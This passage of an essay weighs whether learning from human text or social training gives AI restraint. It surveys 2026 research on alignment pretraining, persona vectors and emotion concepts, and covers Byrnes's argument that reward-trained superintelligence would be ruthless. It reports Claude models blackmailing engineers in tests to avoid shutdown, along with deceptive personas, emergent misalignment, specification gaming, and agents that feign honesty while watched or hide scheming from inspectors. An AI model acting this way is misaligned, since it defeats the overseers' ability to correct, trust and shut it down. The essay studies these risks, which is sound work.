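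With these protections, the networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes, including 270 in which they had to speak without saying anything hurtful. The veto held however large the rewards for the child's own task were, but large rewards could outweigh a fixed penalty for harm unless the rewards were capped and the penalty was large enough. The coffee robot attacked for the same reason once enough coffees were at stake.

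Balogh could write down a complete definition of harm because the experiment's worlds are so small. Rini gives an example of how hard this is outside such worlds. A pianist will die unless a surgeon amputates her gangrenous hand, but in her fever she says she would rather die than lose it. A robot surgeon with a rule against causing harm would still have to decide which outcome counted as harm.

The experiment also leaves Hinton's main hope untested, since Balogh has no general result on whether the child would choose to keep the veto. Hinton expects a caring AI to keep its instinct because it wants people to live. Balogh's child pursues its own reward within the veto's limits, so if it could ever remove the veto, that reward would give it a reason to do so.

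## Whether learning from human writing amounts to socialisation

Yudkowsky in 2001 and Demski in 2012 discussed machines that people would program by hand or raise from scratch. The leading AI systems of 2026 were instead pretrained on human writing. They were not raised by anyone, but the text they learned from includes many accounts of parents raising children. If learning from such text can restrain an agent, premise 2 fails for these systems, because something other than social development would restrain them.

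### What prediction teaches

A model can't predict what people write without learning a lot about how they behave. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a short story that a pretrained model completed. Linda asks her former colleague David for a job reference. David secretly wants the job himself, so he writes her a lukewarm one. Continuing such a story well requires some grasp of what both people want and what David owes Linda.

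Marks and colleagues call the characters that a model can simulate *personas*. On their account, pretraining teaches a model a huge range of personas, based on real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Later stages of training, called *post-training*, turn the model into a usable product. These stages refine one persona, the Assistant, which users talk to by default.

Some of what models learn this way is subtle. Lazar (2024), in *Frontier AI Ethics*, asked ChatGPT to imagine that it was an assistance robot and that a woman was leaving a supermarket with several bags and reaching for a small child's hand. ChatGPT answered that it would be better to carry the shopping than to hold the child's hand, because hand-holding is intimate and a stranger might make both of them uncomfortable. It added that the woman might decline its help.

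According to Lazar, moral behaviour in people relies on moral concepts, a sensible way of organising them, the motivation to act on them and self-control. Before language models, AI could not grasp even the concepts. The supermarket answer shows that ChatGPT had them, but a con man who understands trust can still lack the motivation to act morally.

Pretraining alone doesn't produce restraint. Lazar describes models at that stage as "horrible", because they reliably reproduce the toxic material in their training text. Post-training with human feedback made them fit for public use, and that feedback is a limited form of socialisation. A well-behaved chatbot is therefore poor evidence about what pretraining alone can do.

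### What prediction leaves out

Pretraining, like the scripted grandfather's lessons, has no social consequences for the model. When the model predicts a word wrongly, training corrects the prediction in the same way whether the word belongs to an apology or a threat.

A language model also has no single life in which to build a reputation. Lazar notes that language models keep no memory beyond the text they are processing unless developers add external storage. Without it, a model that deceives a customer in the morning has no record of the deception when the same customer returns in the afternoon.

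The essay *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* predicts that better memory and continuous learning will give AI agents a more human-like identity. But it also argues, much as Yudkowsky did about upbringing, that teaching a model to understand ethics won't replace the inborn mechanisms behind human consideration. If so, an agent might remember people perfectly without caring whether it lost them.

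One of the essay's readers pointed out that a language model has no peer group either, so it is not subject to the peer pressure that has led many ordinary people to take part in atrocities.

### Changing what a model reads about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested directly whether text can shape conduct. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. This is small by current standards. Each model trained on 500 billion *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and then on another 50 billion of mostly higher-quality text. The main difference between the models was what this text contained about AI:

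- The ordinary model learned from unfiltered text.
- For the filtered model, the researchers removed most discussion of AI, along with unflattering portrayals of other intelligent non-humans.
- The "bad AI" model learned from the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents in which AI systems choose harmful actions. These made up about 1 per cent of the total.
- The "good AI" model had the same proportion of documents in which AI systems face similar choices, act well and explain why they rejected the alternative.

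The researchers then asked each model what an AI should do in 4,174 situations, giving it two options for each. In one situation, the AI is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The harmful option always had some practical appeal, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, but not the other 1,503.

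The table shows how often each model chose the harmful option. For the last column, the researchers gave all four models the same post-training and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Model | Covered questions | Questions with no matching documents | Covered questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| "Bad AI" | 51% | 40% | 21% |
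| "Good AI" | 9% | 6% | 9% |

A model that guessed at random would choose the harmful option half the time. The 45 and 51 per cent figures are close to this, so they may partly reflect small models failing to understand the questions. Guessing can't explain the 9 per cent figure, though. The "good AI" model also chose the harmful option on only 6 per cent of questions without matching documents, so it had not simply memorised answers.

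Post-training consisted of 2.15 million example conversations, followed by 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. Afterwards, the "good AI" model still behaved best. Surprisingly, the "bad AI" model behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

The effect of the harmful documents depended heavily on when they were added. When the researchers added them only in about the last 1 per cent of training before post-training, the model chose the harmful option 74 per cent of the time, and still 43 per cent of the time after post-training. Adding the good documents at the same late point worked almost as well as including them throughout, so on this test a model didn't need to learn good conduct from the beginning.

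The "good AI" model may have learned something quite narrow. Its training documents described emergencies much like those in the test. In a separate comparison, gentler material, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and steadfast AI companion, worked far less well. The "good AI" model gave fewer manipulative and callous answers on a personality test, but its general personality hardly changed. The models were also too weak to carry out long tasks, so the experiment measured only which action they selected in written scenarios.

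### Adding judgements to the text

Removing bad examples does not always stop a model from giving harmful answers. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) showed this with an invented world of drugs and their effects. The rules allowed answers warning patients that a drug causes heart failure, but not answers recommending a drug to cause it. The researchers deleted every example of the forbidden answers, but a small model could still produce them by reversing the side effects. It did so in 31 per cent of tests in which an attacker wrote the opening words of its reply, and in 43 per cent after some further, harmless training.

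Deleting all mention of dangerous effects nearly eliminated the harmful answers, but accuracy on innocent questions fell from 73 to 54 per cent. Li and colleagues got better results by leaving the side effects in and inserting short *safety reflections* throughout the text, in which a classifier labelled the preceding passage safe or unsafe. An unsafe label ended the document, so the model learned to stop there. Harmful answers fell to 8 per cent and 2 per cent in the two tests, with no loss of accuracy.

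A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with this method on 100 billion tokens of real web text resisted attacks better than a conventionally trained model did. The verdicts seem to have taught it to check its own output, which is useful but is little evidence of whether it cares what happens to anyone.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, came closer to imitating an upbringing. Three members of their team had helped propose "model raising", an idea the experiment partly tests. They annotated about a tenth of the pretraining documents with first-person comments that judge the preceding text against a written set of values. In trials with smaller models, third-person comments hardly improved adherence to those values.

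Two models with 3 billion parameters received the same comments, one throughout pretraining and the other only near the end. The researchers then gave both models moral dilemmas unlike anything the comments had targeted. The model that received the comments throughout chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often. The gap was only 4 points between smaller models trained on less text, so receiving the comments early may matter more as models grow. This differs from the Alignment Pretraining result, perhaps because that paper's questions were much closer to its training documents than these dilemmas were to the comments.

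The researchers also disabled the internal mechanism that the models used to refuse requests. The models' resistance to *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers, then collapsed. But the models that had received comments from the start still made better choices in the dilemmas than the others, so their values did not depend entirely on a habit of refusing.

The early comments gave this advantage in the dilemmas only if post-training used the same reflective voice, so that the Assistant took on the character of the "I" in the comments. With ordinary chat examples, most of the advantage disappeared, because the model answered as a different character from the decent one it had learned in pretraining.

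### Evidence that models absorb restraint

On the hopeful reading, a model that learns to represent considerate people also acquires some of what makes them considerate, and post-training makes this its normal way of acting. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives this reading some support. It reports that patterns of internal activity corresponding to character traits appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of one model's pretraining, and that researchers could still use most of them to alter the finished model's behaviour. The Assistant therefore seems to be built partly from traits the model learned by predicting people.

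Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found similar patterns for emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They recorded the model's internal activity as it wrote stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They then strengthened some of these patterns while the model chose between activities. Strengthening "blissful" increased its preference for an activity, and strengthening "hostile" reduced it. The patterns also influenced how often the model flattered users, cheated on tasks or used blackmail in tests.

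Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that the model feels anything. They found no emotional state persisting in its internal activity, although the model could track one by referring back to earlier parts of a conversation. Their results still weaken the claim that models entirely lack what upbringing acts on in children. If a learned concept of guilt affects behaviour somewhat as guilt does, correction during training may be able to act on that concept.

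Experiments at Anthropic suggest that moral lessons can carry over from one kind of situation to another. In fictional tests, earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this mainly to safety training that covered conversations but not situations in which the model acts on its own. In those situations, the model relied on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining. When the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's intended values and on stories that portrayed admirable AIs but were not about blackmail, its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent.

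In another experiment, they gave Claude Sonnet 4 thousands of examples of an AI resisting temptations similar to those in the tests. This reduced misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples in which the AI also explained its values reduced it to about 3 per cent. Training the model to advise users on their own ethical dilemmas worked at least as well, with far less text. A model that had only memorised the right answers to the tests would be unlikely to behave better after learning to advise other people.

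This reading would be doubtful if a model's restraint depended on its role, since a considerate person stays considerate when somebody gets their name wrong. Kutasov and colleagues found signs of such dependence too. In a test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Later models also answered questions about values differently depending on whether the researchers asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think.

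### Evidence that models only portray it

On the sceptical reading, a model has only learned what a considerate assistant would say and do, and it plays that character when the situation calls for it. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) explains why training might not distinguish this from real consideration. Early in post-training, a model could infer that it is supposed to play a genuinely good AI, or a deceptive one that behaves well for now. Both characters would give the same answers, so training would have no error to correct.

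Pretraining text contains many examples of deceptive characters. Marks and colleagues wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, which was about being careful not to reveal a secret goal. The model's continuation identified the goal as making paperclips. The researchers think it extremely unlikely that training after pretraining had encouraged this goal, which is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. Because the opening strongly suggested a deceptive character, the result shows only that the model could produce one.

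Models also learn human vices. A model trained to write insecure code without telling the user may also begin to express a wish to harm people, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. Marks and colleagues discuss a study that traced this effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o partly to an internal feature that also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. The narrow training had apparently brought out a kind of character that the model had already learned from its training text.

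In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) compared portraying a belief with something closer to having one. They made a language model speak as Darwin and other historical figures, who held some beliefs now known to be false. A *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, estimated how far the model treated those beliefs as true, on a scale where 0 is typical of statements it treats as false and 1 of statements it treats as true. They also measured how often the model stood by a false claim when challenged.

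| Training | Shift towards "true" | Stood by the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of the character's answers | +0.05 | 14% |
| Fuller character training, from a written description of the character | +0.12 | 62% |
| Training that causes emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% |

The last row involves different claims, such as denials of historical atrocities, so the comparison is rough. Simply instructing the model to play a character also changed what it said, with little change in its internal state. A model can therefore portray a view without holding it, and some kinds of training move it from portraying the view towards holding it. Fuller character training, the closest of the three to how developers shape an assistant, had an intermediate effect. But the study concerned beliefs about facts, and nobody has shown that restraint works in the same way. The probe might also be detecting how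 likely a statement is to appear in text.

The sceptical reading would be weaker if a model showed restraint when it was not playing a considerate character. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) placed models in simulated versions of books and scripts and compared how they acted with and without an assigned character. In about three choices out of four, the model's default action was already acceptable for the character. In the rest, the model tended to hold back where the character would have pressed on. Some of this restraint probably comes from the model rather than the assigned character.

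Marks and colleagues found another case, in which the Assistant's preferences affected what Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in a user's voice. They had the model continue a message from a user who was about to toss a coin. Heads meant an easy probability problem, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water supply. The model wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across many versions of the experiment, the same model before post-training usually showed no clear preference.

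Neither result is conclusive, because post-training may have made harmful text less likely everywhere. The model would then have a general habit of avoiding certain words rather than a concern for the people who drink the water.

### What is doing the portraying

The difference between the two readings matters most if something other than the Assistant is in control. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about this. At one end, the model is an alien agent, nicknamed a "shoggoth" after a fictional monster, that plays the Assistant for its own purposes and could stop. At the other, the model is like an operating system that runs the character but has no goals of its own, so the only goals are the character's.

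If the operating-system view is right, the model's portrayal of the Assistant hides no agent with wishes of its own. The Assistant's restraint would then be real enough to count against premise 2 as long as the model kept playing the Assistant. Marks and colleagues offer modest evidence for this view. When they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual chat format, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file. An agent with its own goals might have used the opportunity to pursue them.

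They still regard the question as open, and expect that much more reward training could create agency that does not come from any human-like character. Byrnes's exception for AI that gets its abilities by imitating people would no longer apply to such a system.

Premise 2 is therefore too strong for current language models. Human writing has given them some of the restraint that an upbringing gives people, and better-chosen text can strengthen it. But this restraint belongs mainly to one of the many characters a model can produce, and a changed name or a little bad training can bring out a different one.

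## Agents that learn from their own experience instead of from people

Language models learn some of their restraint from human writing. Several prominent researchers want to build AI that doesn't depend on human writing, because they think it limits what a machine can discover. Their work comes closest to producing the unsocialised agents that the argument is about.

### Learning from nothing by reward

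The classic example is AlphaZero, a program that the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017 to play chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). It started with the rules of each game and a neural network that suggests promising moves for any position and estimates who will win. The network's settings were random at first, so its answers were worthless.

AlphaZero improved by playing against itself. Before each move it searched through possible continuations, focusing mostly on moves that its neural network rated highly. The search usually found a better move than the network had first suggested. The only reward was whether AlphaZero won, drew or lost the game. Training then brought the network's suggestions closer to the moves the search had chosen, and its predictions of each game's result closer to the actual result. A better network made the next searches better, and after millions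 of games AlphaZero could beat the strongest existing programs.

AlphaZero learned without examples of good moves from people. Human examples can hold such a program back, though perhaps less than its admirers suggest. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, say that removing human games from training raised DeepMind's Go program from about 3,700 to over 5,000 on the Elo scale of playing strength. With a gap of 1,300 points, the weaker player would win about one game in 1,800. But DeepMind had meanwhile also improved the network and the training method. AlphaGo Master, which had most of those improvements but started from human games, reached about 4,850, so most of the gain came from better engineering.

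### The case for an "era of experience"

David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI should return to learning mainly from its own actions. Sutton helped to found reinforcement learning, and Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero. AlphaZero discovered strategies that changed how people play chess and Go, but its method worked only on closed problems with an exact score. Language models can attempt almost any task, but Silver and Sutton think that imitating people is unlikely to take them beyond human ability in many important fields, because the training text doesn't contain ideas that nobody has had yet, such as new theorems.

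They want to combine the strengths of both, and they cite AlphaProof as a system already moving that way. AlphaProof began with about 100,000 formal proofs based on human mathematics. It then generated 100 million more, a thousand times as many, by trying steps in a program that checks proofs.

The agents Silver and Sutton propose would learn over months or years instead of starting over with each conversation. They would act through computers, instruments and robots, and might reason in ways very different from human thought. Silver and Sutton point out that an agent trained on human reasoning from 1,000 years ago would have explained physical problems in religious terms, and that to do better it would have to test its ideas against the world.

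The largest change is in how agents are rewarded. At present, a human expert often judges an agent's answer before anyone has tried it. Silver and Sutton prefer *grounded rewards*, which measure what happens as a result. For example, someone would bake a cake and report how it tasted, instead of an expert rating the recipe. A health assistant's reward might combine a user's resting heart rate, sleep and daily steps.

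An agent that learns from its own experience may still learn from people. Silver and Sutton note that a dog learns entirely from experience, but its experience includes humans. In one version of their plan, a separate neural network would turn a request such as "improve my fitness" into a reward, and feedback on the user's satisfaction would gradually correct that reward. Such an agent would have some of the socialisation that AlphaZero lacked, because how it treated people would affect what it learned.

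Silver and Sutton accept that learning from experience will increase some safety risks. People will have fewer chances to step in when an agent acts on its own for months, and non-human reasoning may be harder to interpret. But they also expect three benefits:

- An agent could notice that its behaviour was upsetting people and change it.
- People could correct a bad reward by trial and error. If an agent were making too many paperclips, signs of human concern could alter its reward before it used up the Earth's resources.
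- Experience in the physical world takes time. A new drug still needs trials, however quickly an AI designs it, and this may slow down AI's improvement of itself.

The first two benefits depend on the agent allowing the correction and on people noticing the problem in time. The agent might simply hide the signs of concern, as could any agent that learns from approval. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that perfect alignment is not guaranteed. The third benefit is real for drug trials but doesn't apply to all learning. AlphaProof, for example, generated its 100 million proofs without physical experiments.

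### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Both men now have companies. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is in London. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round in European history, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Four of the six people it added as cofounders in September had worked with Silver at DeepMind. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reports that the company chose Google Cloud in June to supply its computing power.

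Ineffable is trying to build what Silver calls a *superlearner*. Huang and Lin, whose firm Sequoia is an investor, describe it as an agent that learns from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it", without pretraining or imitation. They hope it will rediscover language, science and mathematics and then go further. According to Physics World, Silver told an audience in Heidelberg that the deepest question is how an AI can learn for itself, and that giving it what humans already know does not answer that question.

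Index Ventures, another investor in the company, says in *The Superlearner* that it questioned Silver hard about governance, culture and his long-term plans. It quotes him as saying that the company should represent "the best of humanity, for humanity". This describes the company's purpose but does not explain what would make the superlearner care about anyone. A mind that had to rediscover language would not have read any stories about kindness.

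Sutton founded Oak Lab in Toronto with his former student Khurram Javed. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that both left the AI company Keen Technologies to do so. In The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, Sutton calls current deep learning "weak and inefficient". He mainly objects that a language model's internal settings, or *weights*, stop changing after its release.

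If a developer keeps training a network on each new experience, the network tends to lose what it learned before. To address this, Oak Lab gives every weight its own learning speed, so that a new experience changes a few weights a lot and most of them almost not at all. It also adds new random units from time to time, and training keeps the useful ones. The goal is an agent with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. Javed says this is impossible with current technology but could be feasible in five to ten years.

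*The Oak Architecture*, Sutton's outline of the design, describes an agent that sets its own subtasks based on features it has discovered in its environment. Most would presumably be harmless, such as reaching a doorway. But no person would have chosen them, so checking the reward the designers wrote would not be enough to tell what the agent was trying to do at a given moment.

Oak Lab's agents would be less cut off from people than Ineffable's. In Sequoia's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed says that human culture should be part of an agent's experience, and that he doesn't object to pretraining as long as the agent keeps learning afterwards. Sutton expects many separate minds that share one design but have different experiences. That would provide the peers that Demski thought would make AI safer, but it would also make testing harder, because a copy could change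 considerably after passing its tests.

The interviewer asked whether humans would become irrelevant if everything went right. Sutton said he didn't think so at all, and that the world would become more exciting and interesting for them. He did not describe any mechanism that would keep agents on good terms with people.

### Byrnes's argument that such agents would be ruthless

Steven Byrnes had already answered Silver and Sutton in *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He stressed there that he and they were both discussing future systems in which reinforcement learning plays a much larger part than it did in OpenAI's model o3. In February 2026 he gave a more general version of his case in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The argument has seven steps:

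1. Suppose an AI can run innovative companies for years or invent new sciences without help. It could not do this by choosing actions at random, so something must explain how it finds the right ones.
2. Only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI imitates skilled people, or it wants certain outcomes and searches for actions that bring them about. Byrnes calls the search *consequentialism*, which here has nothing to do with the ethical theory of that name.
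3. An AI that imitates people also picks up their restraint, since most people aren't ruthless. Byrnes thinks that language models get nearly all their abilities this way.
4. The search is ruthless unless something prevents it, because its purpose is to find whatever works. "It's good if the human is happy" becomes a goal of making happiness as certain as possible, and forcibly drugging the human might achieve that. "It's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying".
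5. Human brains also search for ways to get what they want, but evolution gave people social instincts that make them care about others.
6. Nobody yet knows how to give a machine something equivalent.
7. Imitation can't take an AI far beyond human knowledge. An AI that gets there must rely on the search, whether it is an entirely new kind of system or a heavily modified language model.

Byrnes concludes that superintelligent AI will be ruthless unless someone makes a technical breakthrough first. He would be happy for a ruthless AI to play chess or design computer chips.

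As evidence for the fourth step, he cites a 2020 DeepMind article on *specification gaming*, in which an agent meets the literal terms of its reward without doing what its designers wanted. Two of the best-known cases involve a boat and a Lego brick.

Researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, by rewarding it for the game's score. They expected it to race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and went round in circles hitting them. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, yet its average score was about 20 per cent higher than that of human players.

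DeepMind researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. They rewarded the arm according to the height of the red brick's bottom face. The arm turned the red brick upside down, which raised the bottom face without any stacking.

Both sets of researchers could simply rewrite the reward, but they discovered the loophole only after the agent had used it.

### Objections and replies

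These examples can't show how such an agent would treat a person, because the boats it rammed had nobody aboard, and people who ram boats in video games can be kind to their friends. They do show that a search finds ways to increase whatever the reward literally measures. If an assistant is rewarded for a user's reported happiness, it could raise the report without doing what the designers intended, as happened with the bottom of the brick.

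A reader of Byrnes's essay suggested that an agent would pursue its own learned concepts, which might include loyalty or keeping promises. But the reader also warned that a powerful search could find plans that score very highly on the agent's concept of loyalty without being loyal, because every learned concept has errors that the search can exploit.

#### People are not ruthless

Humans look like a counterexample, since they plan, learn from reward and built a civilisation, yet most of them aren't sociopaths. Byrnes agrees, and takes this as evidence that a safe design probably exists. He says only "probably" because producing a considerate human might require a human body and a childhood in a human community at human speed, and he doesn't think developers could reproduce those conditions for an AI. If he is right, socialisation might be necessary for restraint, but developers couldn't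 use it to make an AI safe.

Other readers thought humans evolved to be considerate because their companions were good at spotting fake concern. A person who only pretended to care about friends would eventually lose them. Developers could put AI under similar pressure and also inspect its internal workings.

Byrnes replied that a ruthless agent can copy any strategy that works for a considerate one. For example, it will be honest while people are watching if honesty earns the most reward. He also doubts that keeping up a pretence is hard, since people easily switch between discussing a television show's plot and discussing its actors. Inspection might well reveal that an agent was scheming, but developers would then have to decide what to do. Training the same system again would probably give the same result, and training it to look innocent might teach it to hide its thoughts better.

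His point about copying is strongest for an agent that can reliably tell when nobody is watching. A less able agent, like the weak one in Demski's account of upbringing, might lose more from misjudging this than it gains by cheating.

#### A human-like start might last

Many developers plan to add more reward training to language models rather than train agents from scratch. Some readers expected the resulting agents to pursue goals energetically but keep human-like values. One reader put the chance of this above 50 per cent if developers kept training the model's character.

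Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a box with a virtual world for thousands of years. Humans in a comparable position, starting in 30,000 BC, invented writing, science and industry with no outside help. To do the same, the models would have to keep learning, and they would need a way to select which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right to them, their errors would build up. Byrnes thinks the test must be whether an idea works, which would again require the search. Over the centuries, the influence of the original human text would fade.

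Suppose, for example, that each century adds as much new training as the human text originally provided. After nine centuries, the human text is a tenth of the total. The reader who favoured character training proposed making it a permanent part of the mixture. If it were always a fifth of the new training, its share of the total would never fall much below a fifth. But these shares don't measure influence on behaviour, so they can't settle the dispute.

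The sealed-box test is also very hard to pass. Proving a famous theorem would not be enough for a language model to pass it, because Byrnes requires whole new fields that build on one another without human input. AI could therefore become extremely useful, and perhaps dangerous, well before it could pass.

#### There may be more than two routes

Several readers asked how Byrnes knew that imitation and search were the only options. He replied that conventional programming also produces impressive results but probably not superintelligence, and that if another promising approach existed, many people would be working on it. This is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't rule out a method nobody has thought of.

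Readers also proposed mixed approaches. In one, a model could think for a long time, keep its best work and train on it. Byrnes expects some mistakes to slip through and later rounds to build on them. In another, a program could organise many language models that pass notes to one another. Byrnes compares this to inventing linear algebra with a series of workers who are each dismissed after an hour. However good the notes were, no worker would have time to understand the new concepts well enough to add to them.

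These replies mostly concern whether the mixtures would be powerful enough, not whether they would be ruthless. One reader pointed out that people also learn from things that merely surprise them, which is neither imitation nor a search for a desired outcome. The division into two seems too sharp to describe real systems, which could combine imitation and search in any proportion. It is more useful as a warning that an agent's restraint may weaken as it relies more on search.

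Byrnes also said he would "definitely" feel confused if a company trained a model from random settings by reward alone, without any pretraining, and the model wasn't psychopathic. That result would count against his argument. Ineffable is attempting something very close to this kind of training, so its superlearner could become the most direct test.

### Whether the research raises the total risk

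Even if Byrnes is right about the agents, research on them raises the total risk only if it brings them about sooner, makes them more likely to lead the field, or displaces safer designs.

The earlier formula for the effect of research left out timing. It used *p* for the probability that an unsocialised agent would have come first anyway, *d* for what the research adds to *p*, *u* and *a* for the risks from that agent and from the AI it displaces, and *e* for the amount by which safety lessons lower *u*. Now suppose that the research also brings the agent forward by *s* years, and that each lost year of safety work would have reduced *u* by *r*. The total risk then changes by

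*d* × (*u* − *a*) + (*p* + *d*) × (*s* × *r* − *e*).

The figures in the table are invented, with *p* at 40 per cent, *u* at 30 per cent, *a* at 20 per cent and *r* at one percentage point.

| Effect of the research | *d* | *s* | *e* | Change in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches safety lessons only | 0 | 0 | 2 points | −0.8 points |
| Brings the agent sooner only | 0 | 2 years | 0 | +0.8 points |
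| Makes the agent likelier to lead only | 10% | 0 | 0 | +1 point |
| Brings it sooner and makes it likelier to lead | 10% | 2 years | 0 | +2 points |
| The same, with safety lessons | 10% | 2 years | 4 points | 0 |

The answer also depends on what the agent displaces. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions instead of pursuing goals in it. If the research displaced a design like that, with an *a* of 5 per cent, making the agent more likely to lead would add 2.5 points instead of one. Sutton suggests in the Sequoia interview that large language models "might be at risk" if Oak Lab succeeds. Replacing them with agents that had absorbed no restraint from human writing would probably make things worse.

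The two companies may matter more than their size suggests. Javed says the big laboratories are locked into their products and can't pursue work that makes results worse before it makes them better. If so, few others would do this work soon, and a small company could make these agents arrive years earlier. But Byrnes thinks the market for AI that can work out new things by itself is so large that somebody will eventually build it unless someone stops them by force. On his view, one laboratory can change when it is built and perhaps how it is designed, but probably not the outcome.

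Learning from experience might not become the leading approach either. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: larger models and more data, a change of paradigm, better coordination between agents, and AI that improves itself. Silver's and Sutton's programmes belong mainly to the second. If another route reaches superintelligence first, their agents may add little risk, though the leading systems could still use their learning methods.

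### What would lower the risk

Closed simulations are an obvious place to study these agents, and AlphaZero's games were a simple example. Researchers could put agents in a virtual world with simulated people and no internet connection. They could give some agents a reward that depends on those people's welfare and others a reward that ignores it, and see which agents harm people when they could gain by doing so.

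It is less clear how much simulations would show about an agent's real behaviour. Sutton says that any simulation is "microscopic" compared with the real world, and that other people's minds are especially hard to simulate. Byrnes worries instead that a smart AI will be able to tell a test from the real world and behave differently in each. Simulations should therefore be most informative about agents that are too limited to tell the difference.

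The benefit also depends on the simulation staying closed off from the real world. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from real users, instruments and markets, because they think the great discoveries will be made there. A laboratory could do much of its early work in simulation and still release the agent afterwards. Limits on release, such as requiring good behaviour in one setting before allowing access to the next, would reduce the risk more than the simulation itself.

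Another of Byrnes's readers proposed separating an agent's model of the world from the part that chooses actions. People could run each plan through the model, check whether it led to deaths and discard any planner that looked suspicious. Byrnes replied that the model might consist of ten million unlabelled concepts with a billion connections, so nobody would know which of them represented a death. He also estimated that a person consults and revises such a model about five times a second. At that rate, people would have to inspect 18,000 plans an hour from an agent working at human speed. An automatic inspector could keep up, but researchers would first have to be able to tell what the concepts represented.

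Developers could avoid some of the danger by limiting agents trained from scratch to narrow tasks such as chip design, where ruthlessness does little harm. For broader agents, Byrnes wants a research field for designing rewards that would do for machines what social instincts do for people. One reader hoped that well-behaved language models would help with this work. Byrnes noted that capable humans could already be doing it, but that perhaps a thousand times as much money and effort goes into making these agents more powerful as into making them safe. He saw no reason for this balance to change if language models did the research.

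## Whether socialisation survives later training

Byrnes and his readers disagreed about whether a language model's human-like starting point would survive extensive training by reward. The same question applies to an agent that people have deliberately socialised. A company might spend months teaching an assistant to be discreet, then train it further with a program that checks only whether it finished its tasks. The model of socialisation that Brennan and colleagues published in November 2026 predicts the effect of such training.

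### The task or the rule

The agent in the model repeatedly chooses between two actions. The *task action* finishes the job, and the *conduct action* obeys a rule that conflicts with finishing it. For example, if someone asks an office assistant for a confidential document, sending it is the task action and withholding it is the conduct action.

Many copies of the agent run at once and form a *lineage*. In each round, every copy faces the same situation, and people then reward one of the two actions. Only the copies that chose that action produce new copies. Similarly, companies build on the versions of a model that perform well and withdraw the rest.

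Suppose people reward the task action in 80 per cent of rounds and the conduct action in the other 20 per cent. A single copy does best by always choosing the task, which earns the reward 80 per cent of the time. But if all the copies do this, the lineage dies out the first time people reward conduct. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 copies over ten rounds if people rewarded the task in eight rounds and every successful copy produced two new ones.

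| Share of copies choosing the task | Copies after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 94 |
| 80% | 6,872 |
| 50% | 1,000 |

In the long run, a lineage grows fastest when its copies choose each action as often as people reward it, even though each copy then succeeds only 68 per cent of the time. The minority that chooses conduct protects the lineage in rounds when people reward conduct. This helps only because people judge all the copies by the same standard in any one round, as they would if a platform changed its rules for everyone. If each copy had its own customer with independent opinions, the lineage would grow fastest by always choosing the task.

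If people never reward the task action in a given situation, an agent that matches their judgements never takes it there. Matching therefore produces absolute rules as well as compromises, as long as the agent can learn how often people reward each action.

### Three ways of deciding

A *task-only* agent always chooses the task. This is the best policy in what Brennan and colleagues call a *sandbox*, where an automatic scorer rewards every finished task and ignores conduct, but it fails among people. In the paper's main numerical example, people reward conduct in 61 per cent of rounds, and a task-only lineage lasts 1.6 rounds on average.

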